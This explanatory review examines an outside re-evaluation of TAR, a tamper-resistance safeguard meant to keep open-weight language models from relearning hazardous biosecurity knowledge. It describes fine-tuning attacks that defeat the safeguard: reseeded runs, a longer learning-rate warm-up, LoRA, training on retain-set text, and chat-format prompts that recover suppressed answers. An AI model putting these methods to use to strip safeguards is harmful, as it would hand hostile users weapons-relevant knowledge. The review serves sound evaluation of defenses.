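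The February 2025 version of the paper shows most clearly how far the average score across attacks can differ from the score after the most successful attack. For that version, Tamirisa and colleagues cut the tests to 26 attacks, with a default length of 500 steps, and printed each attack's average score over three runs. The TAR biosecurity model scored 26% or below after 14 of the attacks and above 50% after six. The overall average was 35.2%, but the model scored 68% after the most successful attack, close to the undefended model's 70.5%.

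RMU did worse than TAR against all 26 attacks, and none of them left RMU below 54%. TAR beats RMU by about 30 points on average, but by 3 points if the attacker can pick the best attack against each.

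## Repeating the same attacks with new random seeds

The Princeton–Google re-evaluation found that an attacker can run one attack several times instead of running many of the 26 to find the best. Qi and colleagues took three attacks from the developers' August 2024 list and ran each five times on TAR-Bio-v2, using the developers' code and changing only the order of the training data. For every attack, the best of the five runs brought the model above 60% on WMDP-Bio. The developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third only partly worked.

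### Fifteen runs on one checkpoint

The three attacks differ only in batch size and in whether the learning rate has a warm-up. Each trains all the weights on biology text from the Pile for 1,000 steps, with the AdamW optimizer and a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵.

| Batch size | Warm-up | WMDP-Bio after the attack, as published | Best of five new runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | None | Near guessing | Above 60% |
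| 64 | None | About 45% | Above 60% |
| 64 | 30 steps | Near guessing | Above 60% |

In the same team's tests, the undefended Llama model scores 71.1%, and guessing yields 25%. A run that reaches 60% has therefore recovered about three quarters of the accuracy the safeguard was meant to remove.

The published scores for all three attacks fall within the range of the new runs. So the developers hadn't misreported anything, and someone who reran one of these attacks once might well have got the published score. But each published score came from a single run, and scores varied widely between runs. For two of the three attacks, the published score was near the bottom of the range. Qi and colleagues describe the attack with the warm-up as highly variable and say that it occasionally fails.

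This spread is too wide to be explained by noise in the benchmark. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, while failed and successful runs differ by about 35 points. The order of the data could determine whether the attacked model was guessing or had recovered most of its biology knowledge.

TAR should have resisted the second attack in the table best, because that attack differs from one of the six simulated attackers only in length. Yet it was the only one of the three that had any success in the developers' own test. The runs vary so much that the difference reported in the August paper may have been luck, rather than a sign that smaller batches or a short warm-up weaken an attack.

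The replication is close but not perfect. Qi and colleagues used the released checkpoint and code, made minimal repairs, and checked their work with the developers. However, the August paper reports a score of 24.0% for the biosecurity model before any attack, and Qi and colleagues measured 24.0% for TAR-Bio-v1 and 28.1% for TAR-Bio-v2. The published figures are probably for the first checkpoint, while the new runs attacked its replacement. This mismatch is a serious problem for comparing new scores with published ones, but the argument mostly depends on the differences among five runs of the same attack on the same checkpoint, which the mismatch doesn't affect.

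Reporting only the best of five runs is reasonable here, although it would be cherry-picking in most experiments. An attacker needs only one success and can find the best fine-tuned copy by testing each one on the public WMDP questions.

Repeating the attack also takes little compute. Five runs of 1,000 steps total 5,000 steps, the top of the range the developers gave in August as a reasonable budget for an attacker. They didn't say whether that budget covered one run or all of them. TAR's training involved 48,000 simulated attack steps, so the attacker here does roughly a tenth as much fine-tuning as the defender did.

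### How the seed got lost

The developers would have had trouble finding this variation themselves, because their code tended to present the data in the same order every time.

A training program doesn't normally read a dataset directly. A component called a data loader hands it one batch after another, and a part of the data loader called the sampler decides the order. The developers' code asked for a random order, as most training code does. It then passed the data loader to Accelerate, a software library that helps run training on several chips at once. Qi and colleagues found two ways in which the request for a random order could get lost at that point:

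- The library could replace the random sampler with a sequential one, which goes through the data in the order in which it is stored.
- The library could keep a random sampler but start it from a default seed, overriding whatever seed the user had chosen.

Either way, every run sees the data in the same order, and changing the seed has no effect. Qi and colleagues therefore shuffled the dataset before passing it to the data loader, so that even a sequential sampler would deliver the data in a new order.

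The fault affected TAR's training as well as the tests. The simulated attackers in training also got their data in a fixed order, so when the developers attacked the finished model with the same dataset, their test attacks reused data orders from training. This reuse favored the defense, whereas a fault in the tests alone would only have hidden how much the results varied.

TAR trains a model to resist whole attacks, each a series of updates that depend on particular batches. If the test attack uses the same batches in the same order as in training, the model may do well only because its training fitted it to that series. This is a lot like testing an ordinary model on its training data, where a good score might only show that the model memorized the examples. A good result would then be little evidence of how the model handles an attacker who shuffles the data differently, as any attacker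 would without trying.

The first 64 steps of a test attack would match a simulated attack batch for batch if both used the same batch size and started at the same place in the same order. The part of the Pile forget set that the attackers trained on contains 6,046 passages, so one pass through it in batches of 64 takes about 94 steps. A simulated attack of 64 steps covers 4,096 passages, or about two thirds of a pass. The early steps matter a lot because the attacker's loss on the LLMU model collapsed in fewer than 20.

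The developers' 80–20 split of the forget set doesn't solve this problem because it controls which passages the simulated attackers see but not their order.

Reusing the seeds is only partly like testing on training data. A 1,000-step attack with batches of 64 goes through the passages more than ten times, whereas the simulated attacks never completed one pass. After step 64, the test went beyond anything in the rehearsals, even if the order was familiar. Four of the 28 August attacks also used biology text that was absent from TAR's training, so they had no rehearsed order to repeat. These include the two 5,000-step runs behind the claim about "thousands" of steps, so reused data orders can't explain why TAR withstood them. But the August results don't show how much they would have varied with new seeds.

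### A standard trainer attacked more reliably

The developers had also written their own trainer, the program that carries out a fine-tuning run. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with Hugging Face's SFT Trainer, which is widely used for ordinary fine-tuning. They kept the checkpoint, data and nominal settings the same. The attacks were generally steadier and recovered more of the suppressed knowledge than with the custom trainer.

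With some settings and seeds, fine-tuning TAR-Bio-v2 on the Pile biology text also restored its accuracy on WMDP's chemistry and cybersecurity questions. As with the biology questions, the standard trainer restored accuracy more consistently.

Qi and colleagues don't trace the difference to any particular part of the code. For TAR, they made the standard trainer calculate the loss as the developers' program does, on every token except the padding added to short examples. This rules out the loss calculation as the cause but leaves several other explanations. The cause hardly matters to an attacker, because the standard trainer is free and a natural first choice.

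A bug in fine-tuning code matters more when a defender writes the attack. Someone who trains a model and gets poor results has every reason to look for a bug. A defender has less reason to, because a bug in the attack makes the defense look stronger, which is the result the defender hopes for. Qi and colleagues therefore recommend testing defenses with attack code that many people already use. In a similar case earlier in 2024, Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of the re-evaluation, had shown that fixing one line of code was enough to break Sabre, a defense against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model.

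RepNoise had similar problems. Its code had shuffling switched off and always picked the model's most probable next token, so repeating an attack gave the same result. With shuffling on, the worst of five runs at each of the two higher learning rates left the protected model almost as harmful as the undefended Llama 2 model. RepNoise's custom trainer had also used part of the attack's training to teach the model to predict padding. With the standard trainer, the protected model was as vulnerable as the undefended one. Qi and colleagues found that 75.3% of the test questions also appeared in the data for training and attacking the defense, so they built a new attack set of 4,986 examples and a separate test set of 699 questions. With these sets, RepNoise still made no significant difference.

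### The developers' correction

In the February 2025 version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the fault. When they tested TAR with the data properly shuffled, its resistance was consistent for about 500 steps, but by 1,000 steps the outcome varied between runs. They then redid their main tests with a budget of 500 steps and averaged each attack's results over three random seeds.

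| | August 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning steps claimed in the abstract | "Thousands" | "Hundreds" |
| What the abstract concludes | Tamper-resistance is "a tractable problem" | "Progress on tamper-resistance is possible" |
| Biosecurity attacks | 28 | 26 |
| Attacker's budget | 1,000 to 5,000 steps | 500 steps |
| Repetition | None reported | Three seeds per attack |
| WMDP-Bio before attacks | 24.0% | 28.1% |
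| WMDP-Bio after attacks, average | 31.3% | 35.2% |

In the last two rows, the attacks raised the score by an average of 7.3 points in August and 7.1 in February. But the default attack in the February tests is half as long, and the developers had also retrained the model. TAR did about as well against shorter attacks with shuffled data as it had seemed to do against longer ones, so the similar averages don't show that the fault was harmless.

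The main concession is the change in the number of steps. In August, the developers described an attacker who could run at least 1,000 steps, but they later found consistent resistance only up to 500. That difference is tiny in practice, because an attacker can get from 500 to 1,000 steps by running the same program for twice as long.

The new abstract is more accurate than the old one because it corrects the number of steps, but it still claims too much. It repeats that adversaries "cannot" remove the safeguards, now after hundreds of steps, although the most successful attack in the revised tests left the model at 68%.

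The developers deserve credit for the correction. They reran their tests instead of only softening the wording, and the revised version appeared exactly two months after the re-evaluation. However, the front page of their code repository, *tamper-resistance* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), lists only two updates, the original release and the October replacement of the first checkpoint. It doesn't mention the seed fault, even in a copy labeled "ICLR 2025". Someone who found the code before the paper would have had no warning there about a problem that affects the main use of the attack scripts.

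The paper's ICLR page has the narrowed abstract by Tamirisa and colleagues, without reviews or author replies. The page shows that the conference published the weaker claim, but not whether reviewers had asked for the change. The developers' confirmation of the fault is better evidence of why they narrowed the claim.

### How much five runs can prove

Five runs per attack is a small sample, but it is large enough to show that breaking the safeguard isn't a freak event. Suppose that each run has the same chance p of bringing the model above 60%, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such break in five runs is

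1 − (1 − p)⁵

If each run had a 1% chance of producing a break, an attack would have about a 5% chance of producing at least one in five runs, and the chance that all three attacks would do so would be about 1 in 8,500. If each run had a 20% chance, those probabilities would be 67% and 30%, so results like those of Qi and colleagues would be unremarkable.

The runs are much less informative about the value of p. For the two attacks that the developers had reported as complete failures, scores in the five new runs ranged from near guessing to above 60%. At least one run therefore broke the safeguard and at least one didn't, so there were between one and four breaks. The 95% confidence interval for p is about 0.5% to 72% if there was one break, and about 28% to 99.5% if there were four. These experiments are too few to establish how often a given attack works.

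The three attacks aren't a random sample of the developers' 28. They all use the same dataset, optimizer and learning rate. The results therefore don't show that every attack in the August tests would have succeeded within five tries, but they are a good reason to distrust any of the 28 scores that comes from a single run.

An attacker doesn't need a precise estimate of the success rate. If each run has a 20% chance of success, the attacker needs five runs on average, and ten runs have an 89% chance of producing at least one success. If the chance is 50%, the attacker needs two runs on average. The difference between five runs and two is a few thousand steps of fine-tuning.

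A defender needs far more runs to establish that a break is rare. If an attack succeeds one time in ten, there is a 59% chance that five runs will all fail and a 73% chance that three runs will. The developers' three seeds per attack improve on a single fixed order, but they could easily miss such a weakness. Their finding of consistent resistance up to 500 steps has the same limitation.

Averaging over seeds can hide a rare success, just as averaging over attacks can. Qi and colleagues advise reporting the worst result over all seeds, because a defender can't control which seeds an attacker uses. Suppose three runs of an attack end at 25%, 25% and 65%. The average is 38%, which looks like a partial recovery, although one run restored most of the suppressed knowledge.

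## Attacks with a changed learning-rate schedule, method or data

Qi and colleagues also attacked TAR-Bio-v2 with a different learning-rate schedule, with LoRA, and with training text from the retain set. In all these runs they kept the AdamW optimizer and a peak learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵, one of the two rates in TAR's simulated attacks.

| Attack on TAR-Bio-v2 | Computing cost (operations) | Effect on WMDP-Bio accuracy |
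|---|---|---|
| Forget set, short warm-up, then a constant rate | 8.8×10¹⁷ | Varied widely, sometimes stayed near guessing |
| Forget set, longer warm-up, then a falling rate | 8.8×10¹⁷ | Largely recovered every time |
| Forget set, LoRA, constant rate | 7.1×10¹⁷ | Largely recovered |
| Retain set only, longer warm-up, then a falling rate | 2.5×10¹⁸ | Largely recovered |

The short warm-up and LoRA attacks come from the developers' own list. The compute figures are rough because the tool that produced them counts only the main operations.

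### A gentler schedule

The new schedule has a longer warm-up than the developers' schedule, and the learning rate then falls gradually instead of staying constant. The data, batch size and number of steps are the same. The attack's success depended on the seed with the original schedule, but with the new one it consistently recovered most of the suppressed accuracy. It worked even better with the standard Hugging Face trainer. The new schedule also helped restore accuracy on WMDP's chemistry and cybersecurity questions.

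This attack gets a better result than the original schedule with smaller updates and the same amount of compute. Its learning rate is below the peak for most of the run, so the sum of the learning rate over all 1,000 steps is about half that of the original schedule.

A long warm-up is not an unusual choice either. Tamirisa and colleagues tried training most of the rival safeguards in their comparison with and without a warm-up, and settled on one more than three times as long as any they used in their attacks.

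### What goes wrong in the first steps

To find out why the schedule mattered, Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss and the size of the gradient at each step. In two of the developers' attacks that often failed, the gradients were extremely large in the first few steps, and the loss jumped. With the new schedule, most of the jump disappeared and the loss fell smoothly towards zero. They suspect that the large gradients cause oversized updates, which damage the model before it can learn anything, and that it stays damaged for the rest of the run.

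A model with one weight shows how step size can decide the outcome of an attack. Suppose the attacker wants to bring the weight θ to 0, and the loss is cθ²/2, where a larger c means a steeper loss. The gradient is cθ, so one step of ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η changes θ to (1 − ηc)θ.

- **Ordinary model.** With c = 1 and η = 0.5, each step halves the distance to the goal.
- **Steeper model, same learning rate.** With c = 10 and η = 0.5, each step multiplies the weight by −4. It goes from 1 to −4 to 16, and the loss explodes.
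- **Steeper model, smaller learning rate.** With c = 10 and η = 0.05, each step halves the distance again.

The goal is equally reachable in all three cases, but the model with the steeper loss needs smaller steps. If the loss is steep only near the starting weights, a learning-rate warm-up lets the attacker take small steps there and normal steps afterwards.

AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size, so a gradient a thousand times larger doesn't produce an update a thousand times larger. On the first step, nearly every weight moves by about the learning rate, however large its gradient. The large gradients may therefore be mostly a symptom of a loss so steep around TAR's weights that even a normal update overshoots. A burst of huge gradients can also stay in the running average for hundreds of steps and shrink later updates, which would slow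 any repair. Hugging Face's trainer caps the size of gradients by default, which may be one reason attacks with it were steadier.

The evidence for the diagnosis is good but incomplete. The longer warm-up must have removed the early jump, since the decay comes later. But Qi and colleagues changed both at once, so the decay may have contributed to the consistent recovery. The recovery on WMDP, which the attacker doesn't train on, is better evidence than the near-zero loss, because the attack goes through the same passages more than ten times and the model could have memorized them.

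### A real barrier or an accident of optimization?

In the February 2025 version of their paper, TAR's developers, Tamirisa and colleagues, treat the attacker's high loss as a sign that the method is working as intended. TAR's training favors weights from which a simulated attack ends in high uncertainty, whatever the cause, so disrupting the attacker's training run counts as a success.

An attacker with enough of the right data could always teach a model the missing knowledge again, so any defense against fine-tuning has to make optimization harder in some way. The fact that TAR does this through bad first steps isn't a decisive objection. Its strength depends on how much effort and computing an attacker needs to get past those steps, and here attackers only had to change one of the most ordinary settings in fine-tuning, with no extra computing.

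The barrier also seems to reflect which attacks the developers simulated during training. None of those attacks used a warm-up, so little in the training favored weights that resist one. The two 5,000-step attacks in the August tests had no warm-up either. They show that a run that starts badly may not recover even after many steps, but they don't show that TAR would resist an equally long run that starts well.

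A similar problem had appeared earlier in image classifiers. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that several defenses against adversarial examples seemed strong because attackers couldn't use their gradients properly. Attackers who worked around this problem broke the defenses.

If first-step instability provides most of TAR-Bio-v2's protection, the safeguard could stop some careless attackers but would be less effective against careful ones. It would also explain why attacked TAR models that resist recovery tend to lose their general abilities too, since an unstable run damages more than the model's knowledge of biology.

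### LoRA, other learning rates and other optimizers

Qi and colleagues repeated one of the developers' two successful LoRA attacks, and it largely broke the safeguard again. Apart from LoRA, the attack uses the same settings as a full-parameter attack that the developers had scored at about 45%. With the developers' LoRA settings, the attacker trains about 42 million added parameters, equal to half a percent of the model's weight count. The run takes about a fifth less computing than full-parameter training.

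Surprisingly, the LoRA attack works better than training all the weights, even though it trains far fewer parameters and has no warm-up. The gradient diagnosis suggests that this may be because the product of LoRA's added matrices normally starts at zero, so the first updates change the model only slightly, much as they would in a warm-up. Neither team tested this explanation. If it is right, the schedule attack and the LoRA attack exploit the same weakness, and a version of TAR that resisted small first steps might do better against both.

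Tamirisa and colleagues also report in the February version that TAR is weak at some learning rates outside those used in its simulated attacks. The biosecurity training covered only 2×10⁻⁵ and 4×10⁻⁵, a narrow range for a setting that people often vary by a factor of ten or more. A much lower rate would keep the first steps small without warm-up, but it would also slow the attacker's learning for the rest of the run.

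There is less evidence about other optimizers. The developers' August attacks included Adadelta and stochastic gradient descent with momentum, at the same learning rates as AdamW. Both normally need much higher rates; Adadelta's default in PyTorch is 1. If TAR withstood those attacks, it may be because they barely changed the weights.

In another outside test, the MIT thesis *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) used full-parameter and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family that includes LoRA. Zhang found that TAR resisted better than models without safeguards, but that the same attack could succeed under some initializations and fail under others. The abstract mentions no change of optimizer.

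### Recovering biology without the forget set

Qi and colleagues largely restored TAR-Bio-v2's WMDP-Bio accuracy even when they fine-tuned the model only on passages from the retain set, which includes none of the text that TAR was supposed to make it forget. They used the new schedule and got this result with both the developers' code and the standard trainer.

They argue that if a model has truly lost its knowledge of a subject, training it on text without information about that subject shouldn't bring the knowledge back. The retain set shouldn't contain the forgotten information, so they conclude that TAR may hide knowledge instead of removing it. They advise researchers to be careful with words like "unlearning".

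The principle is sound, but the retain set is an imperfect test of it. The developers took 49,984 biology-related passages from the Pile and put those labelled as cellular biology into the forget set and the other 42,426 into the retain set. TAR's training mixed these with general instruction data, but the attack used only the biology-related passages.

The "harmless" text was therefore largely about biology, excluding what one model had classified as cellular biology. WMDP-Bio covers subjects such as virology and genetics, and relevant passages could easily have ended up in the retain set. The developers had already had a similar problem with TAR-Bio-v1, which they replaced after finding biology-related data in its retain set. Some of the recovery could therefore be new learning.

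The training seems more likely to have restored access to knowledge that was still in the weights than to have taught the model most of it again. The attack trains the model on 64,000 passages, about one and a half passes through the dataset. If the model had lost its expert biology knowledge, it would have had to relearn most of what WMDP-Bio tests from that amount of loosely related text, which is hard to believe.

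The recovery on the chemistry and cybersecurity questions, which also occurred in some runs that used only the retain set, offers some support. Biology passages can't teach a model much cybersecurity, so fine-tuning must have reversed damage in that area without supplying the missing facts. However, the developers never meant this checkpoint to forget cybersecurity, and accidental damage may be easier to reverse than deliberate suppression.

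Qi and colleagues ran a cleaner test on RepNoise by fine-tuning the protected model on 100 examples with no harmful questions in them. One set of examples gave the model a more obedient persona, and another came from an ordinary instruction dataset. Either set restored much of the model's tendency to answer harmful questions, which rules out harmful training data as the cause. However, RepNoise's test measures whether a model gives harmful answers, while WMDP measures what it knows, and 100 examples could change a model's behavior more easily than they could teach it a science.

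Jakub Łucki and colleagues reported similar problems with other knowledge-removal methods around the same time. Three of the paper's authors also worked on the TAR re-evaluation, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

### The economics test

By contrast, harmless fine-tuning on economics texts raised the biosecurity model's WMDP-Bio accuracy only from 28.1% to 30.1% in the developers' own test (Tamirisa and colleagues, February 2025 figures). That is about 25 more correct answers on a test of 1,273 questions, an increase close to what chance could produce.

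The economics run, which looks like a direct counterexample because harmless fine-tuning left the safeguard in place, involved much less training than the retain-set attack. Its peak learning rate was a tenth as high, and it lasted 800 steps instead of 1,000. The learning rate summed over the run was at most about a sixth of the attack's total. Its training text also covered a subject much further from biology.

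Either difference could explain the result. The retain-set attack may have depended on its biology content, in which case economics text couldn't restore biology knowledge at any learning rate, or the economics run may have been too gentle to undo the safeguard. Training on economics text with the learning rate and schedule of the retain-set attack would help distinguish these explanations, but neither team reports this experiment. If WMDP-Bio accuracy recovered, the case for hidden knowledge would be very strong; otherwise, the biology in the retain set would look much more important.

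The economics test still answers the developers' original question about an honest user who fine-tunes gently on an unrelated subject. It is less reassuring for a biologist who fine-tunes the model on ordinary biology papers with ordinary settings, and who might accidentally remove the safeguard.

Whether the knowledge was hidden or quickly relearned makes little difference to a hostile user. The attacker may not need hazardous text at all, so defenders can't count on the difficulty of collecting it as a second barrier.

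### Can patching keep up?

TAR's developers, Tamirisa and colleagues, respond to newly found attacks by adding them to the training. This worked against attacks that mix retain-set and forget-set text, reducing average post-attack accuracy from 58.7% to 29.7%.

The patch also seems to have helped against attacks it didn't target. In the August figures, one mixed attack's score fell from 63.9% to 24.7%, and the average over all 28 attacks fell from 50.2% to 31.3%. Only two of the 28 were mixed attacks. If both scores fell by 39 points, they would account for less than 3 points of the 19-point fall in the average, and the rest would have come from other attacks. These were single runs on separately trained models, so luck may have played a part, but this is the best evidence that a developer wouldn't have to patch every possible attack one by one.

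The record on the other weaknesses is less encouraging. The developers still reported the LoRA weakness in February.

The longer warm-up would be awkward to include in training, because it lasts longer than an entire 64-step simulated attack. If the developers copied the schedule exactly, each simulated attack would end while the learning rate was still rising, well before most of the recovery they want to prevent. They could compress the schedule and hope that the resistance carries over to the full version. They could also simulate longer attacks, but they stopped at 64 steps to limit computation.

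The number of combinations also grows quickly. The six simulated attackers combine three kinds of data with two learning rates. Adding three schedules and a choice between LoRA and full-parameter training would bring the total to 36 (3 × 2 × 3 × 2). In 750 updates, TAR would then train against each one about 21 times instead of 125. The developers could train for longer or rely on patches that generalize, but the August figures are weak evidence that they would generalize across so many settings.

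The defender also needs much more compute than the attacker. At the compute per step that Qi and colleagues measured for full-parameter training, TAR's 48,000 simulated attack steps take about 4.2×10¹⁹ operations, nearly 50 times as many as one attack. This estimate excludes the defender's other calculations. To patch the defense, the defender has to repeat the training, while the attacker only has to change a setting.

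Developers also can't patch models that people have already downloaded. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can "unrelease" an open-weight model. A patched version of TAR could protect the next model, but anyone with a copy of TAR-Bio-v2 can keep attacking it. Developers therefore have to find the gaps before release, while attackers can go on looking for years.

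## Tests of the checkpoints without fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues also tested the checkpoints as released, with no further training. They found that TAR-Bio-v1 still had much of the biology knowledge it was supposed to lack. In TAR-Bio-v2 that knowledge was better hidden, but the model often wrote gibberish. This also affects how to interpret the attack results, because a badly damaged model can score much like a well-defended one.

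### A change of prompt format

In the standard WMDP test, the model gets a plain question with four lettered options. The scoring program records whichever letter the model rates most probable as the next token, so the model doesn't have to write anything. TAR-Bio-v1 scores 24.0% on biosecurity this way.

Qi and colleagues changed the test by putting each question in Llama 3's chat format, which marks where the user's message begins and ends. They also let the model write a full reply, and had either OpenAI's GPT-4o or a person pick out the answer. Replies without a recognizable answer counted as wrong. TAR-Bio-v1 then scored above 45%, whether GPT-4o or a person picked out the answers.

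Using the chat format recovers more than two fifths of the accuracy the safeguard seemed to have removed, without any training. It's also hard to call this an attack, since most people would use a model of this kind in that format.

Part of the rise comes from the prompt alone. All the scores below use the first-letter method. The start marker is a special token that opens a text and has nothing to do with biology.

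| Prompt | Undefended Llama 3 | TAR-Bio-v1 | TAR-Bio-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 71.1% | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| Plain question with start marker | 73.2% | 39.8% | 24.3% |
| Chat format | 56.5% | 30.0% | 25.1% |
| Chat format with start marker | 50.2% | 35.4% | 25.1% |

The start marker alone raises TAR-Bio-v1's score by nearly 16 points. Qi and colleagues used both the chat format and the marker in their prompt for the full replies. With that same prompt, the first-letter method gives 35.4%, so reading the whole reply adds about 10 points or more.

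### How first-letter scoring can miss knowledge

The undefended model's score falls by about 21 points when the question is in chat format with the start marker. This is because the model tends to begin a chat reply with a phrase instead of a letter, not because it has lost any biology knowledge.

Suppose a model's reply has a 97% chance of beginning with "The", a 1.2% chance of beginning with A, 0.8% with C, and 0.5% each with B and D. The scoring program records A because it is the most likely of the four letters, but the model's full reply may well be "The correct answer is C".

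First-letter scoring made more sense for older models. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that some could only choose from a fixed set of labels, and others followed instructions too poorly to write an interpretable answer. Chat models can write interpretable answers, but these often differ from their first-letter choices. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on six chat models. For the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the methods disagreed on 51.4% of MMLU questions, and accuracy was 34.9% by first letter and 41.0% by written answer. For the three models from Mistral, accuracy differed between the methods by less than one percentage point.

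The size of the error depends on the model, and TAR-Bio-v1's error is larger than any that Wang and colleagues found on MMLU. Such an error generally makes a model look less capable than it is, so in a test of a safeguard that removes knowledge, it makes the safeguard look better.

The same problem could affect scores after fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues used the standard format to test their fine-tuned models, so some attacks that seemed to fail may have restored more knowledge than the scores show.

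### The contaminated retain set

The developers, Tamirisa and colleagues, traced the leak to TAR's retain set, which included Magpie-Align, a collection of instructions and replies meant to keep the model useful in conversation. They report that Magpie-Align contained a significant amount of forget-set content. Training therefore suppressed this material while also rewarding the model for predicting it. The model may have kept the knowledge mainly for answering instructions, which would explain why the chat format brought it out.

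The developers cleaned the data, trained again with the same method and settings, and released TAR-Bio-v2 in October 2024. Qi and colleagues had finished testing the first checkpoint by then. They repeated the prompt tests on the second and found no jump in either the first-letter results or the full replies.

This is a good answer to the prompt-format result, because the developers identified and corrected a specific mistake and outsiders confirmed that the leak was gone. The fix suggests that the leak came from the data and not from TAR itself. But the developers had published a pre-attack score of 24.0% for a checkpoint that would answer many of the same questions in an ordinary chat.

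The developers also say that their threat model covers attackers who fine-tune the model, not those who attack it through prompts. Excluding elaborate jailbreaks is reasonable, but a knowledge restriction should at least hold when the model is prompted in its own chat format.

TAR also did well against more hostile prompts in a second outside test. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied nine TAR models, eight they trained themselves and the public TAR-Bio-v2. They reported detailed results for the model with the best balance of removed knowledge and remaining ability, but did not say which one it was. The most effective of five prompt attacks raised that model's WMDP-Bio score only from 28% to 29%.

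A low score can mean that the model doesn't know the answer or that it can no longer give one. Reading the full reply doesn't show which is true if the reply is gibberish, because gibberish counts as a wrong answer.

### Replies to harmless biology questions

To see whether TAR had damaged harmless knowledge, Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 basic biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and checked that the answers would be of no use for weapons. They then measured how fluent each model's replies were.

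Their measure was perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text easy to predict. They used GPT-2, a small older model, as the reader. For a reply of N tokens, where GPT-2 gives the i-th token the probability pᵢ,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If GPT-2 gave every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. Ordinary prose has low perplexity because each word makes some continuations much more likely than others, while a random string of tokens has very high perplexity.

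On plain prompts without the start marker, the undefended model's replies averaged 3.8, TAR-Bio-v1's 5.0 and TAR-Bio-v2's 16.4. This was the mildest case for TAR-Bio-v2. In the other three formats its average was between 45.0 and 91.6, while the undefended model's average was never above 6.0.

Perplexity is only a rough guide to quality, since repetitive text is also easy to predict. In one format TAR-Bio-v1 scored 2.4, well below the undefended model's 5.8, but its writing probably wasn't better. TAR-Bio-v2's replies leave little doubt that its output was poor. When the researchers asked it what microbiology is, it produced a string of programming terms mixed with scraps of Korean and Thai. Its definition of enzymes was similar and ended with "1." over and over.

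This is roughly what training for maximum entropy should produce, because sampling evenly from the whole vocabulary gives random tokens from many languages. TAR maximizes entropy only after a simulated attack, but the effect seems to have spread to the unattacked model. Much of the forget set is ordinary text about cell biology, so a question about enzymes is similar to what the developers trained the model to garble.

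Removing the contaminated data from the retain set may have further degraded the model's harmless answers about biology. That data contained restricted knowledge, but it also trained the model to write sensibly about the subject.

### The damage that MMLU missed

The trouble went well beyond biology. Qi and colleagues ran both checkpoints on a range of common tests:

| Test | Task | Undefended | TAR-Bio-v1 | TAR-Bio-v2 |
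|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choose one of four letters | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K | Solve a school mathematics problem in writing | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| MATH | Solve a harder mathematics problem in writing | 20.4% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| BBH | Reason through a difficult puzzle in writing | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval | Complete a computer program | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |

For each test, the researchers tried prompts with and without the start marker and reported the better score. TAR-Bio-v2 did worse with the marker, scoring only 0.1% on GSM8K, 0.2% on BBH and 0% on HumanEval, while the marker barely changed the undefended model's scores on these tests. Qi and colleagues note that the developers of another defense, Booster, had seen similar collapses in TAR checkpoints.

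The developers had reported a sizeable loss on MMLU in August, but these tests showed far more damage. Most of it did not show up on MMLU because that benchmark uses first-letter scoring. The model gets five worked examples and a question, and only has to rank the correct letter above three others. It can do this even if it gives all four letters tiny probabilities and would write nonsense if it had to generate an answer.

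Errors also build up in longer answers. Suppose a model has a 2% chance at each token of lapsing permanently into gibberish. It would complete a one-token answer without failing 98% of the time, but a 100-token solution only about 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). A fault that barely affects MMLU scores could therefore ruin most GSM8K solutions.

Some of the GSM8K loss may come from formatting, because the scoring program accepts a final answer only after a set marker. But strict scoring doesn't explain the sample reply that Qi and colleagues print, which responds to a problem about selling eggs half-sensibly at first and soon turns into fragments of code.

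Che and colleagues provide a neat way to see how much the choice of test matters. They gave each model an "unlearning score", which is the drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy minus the drop in general ability, divided by the largest drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy that would still leave the model at guessing. A perfect method scores 1. General ability was half MT-Bench, which requires written answers, and a quarter each MMLU and AGIEval, another exam with multiple-choice questions. The TAR model's MT-Bench score was 1.2 out of ten, compared with 7.8 for the undefended model, and it lost 10 points on each exam. Its unlearning score was

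(0.42 − 0.38) / 0.45 = 0.09

Without MT-Bench, the same model would have scored (0.42 − 0.10) / 0.45, or about 0.71, and the method would have looked respectable, with a moderate drawback.

Qi and colleagues measured a milder MT-Bench loss for TAR-Bio-v2, from 6.8 to 5.3, when they used the start marker. Without it, the score was 2.3. Prompt format may therefore explain some of the difference between the two teams' results. The teams may also have tested different models, since it is unclear which one Che and colleagues reported.

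### Weaker refusals

TAR-Bio-v2 also complied with harmful requests in general more often than the original model. HEx-PHI has 330 such requests, and GPT-4 grades each reply from 1 to 5. The original model got the most harmful grade on 4.3% of them and TAR-Bio-v2 on 18.8%. On SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 requests, the rate of harmful replies rose from 22.2% to 32.2%. TAR-Bio-v1 did worse on both, at 29.9% and 58.3%.

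Qi and colleagues suggest that TAR's training undid some of the model's earlier refusal training, as also happens when people fine-tune models for harmless purposes. The developers built the biosecurity checkpoints to restrict knowledge, not to strengthen refusals, so this loss isn't a failure at their intended task. An attacker with the weights could remove the refusals anyway. The loss matters more to someone who offers the model to the public without further changes and might assume that the added safeguard makes it safer in every respect.

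### Resistance and damage

These results affect how to interpret a failed attack. If the attacked model scores 25% on WMDP-Bio, the safeguard may have blocked access to the knowledge while leaving the model's other abilities intact. But the model may also have been nearly incoherent before the attack, and the first training steps may have made it fully incoherent. TAR's post-attack average can't distinguish between these cases.

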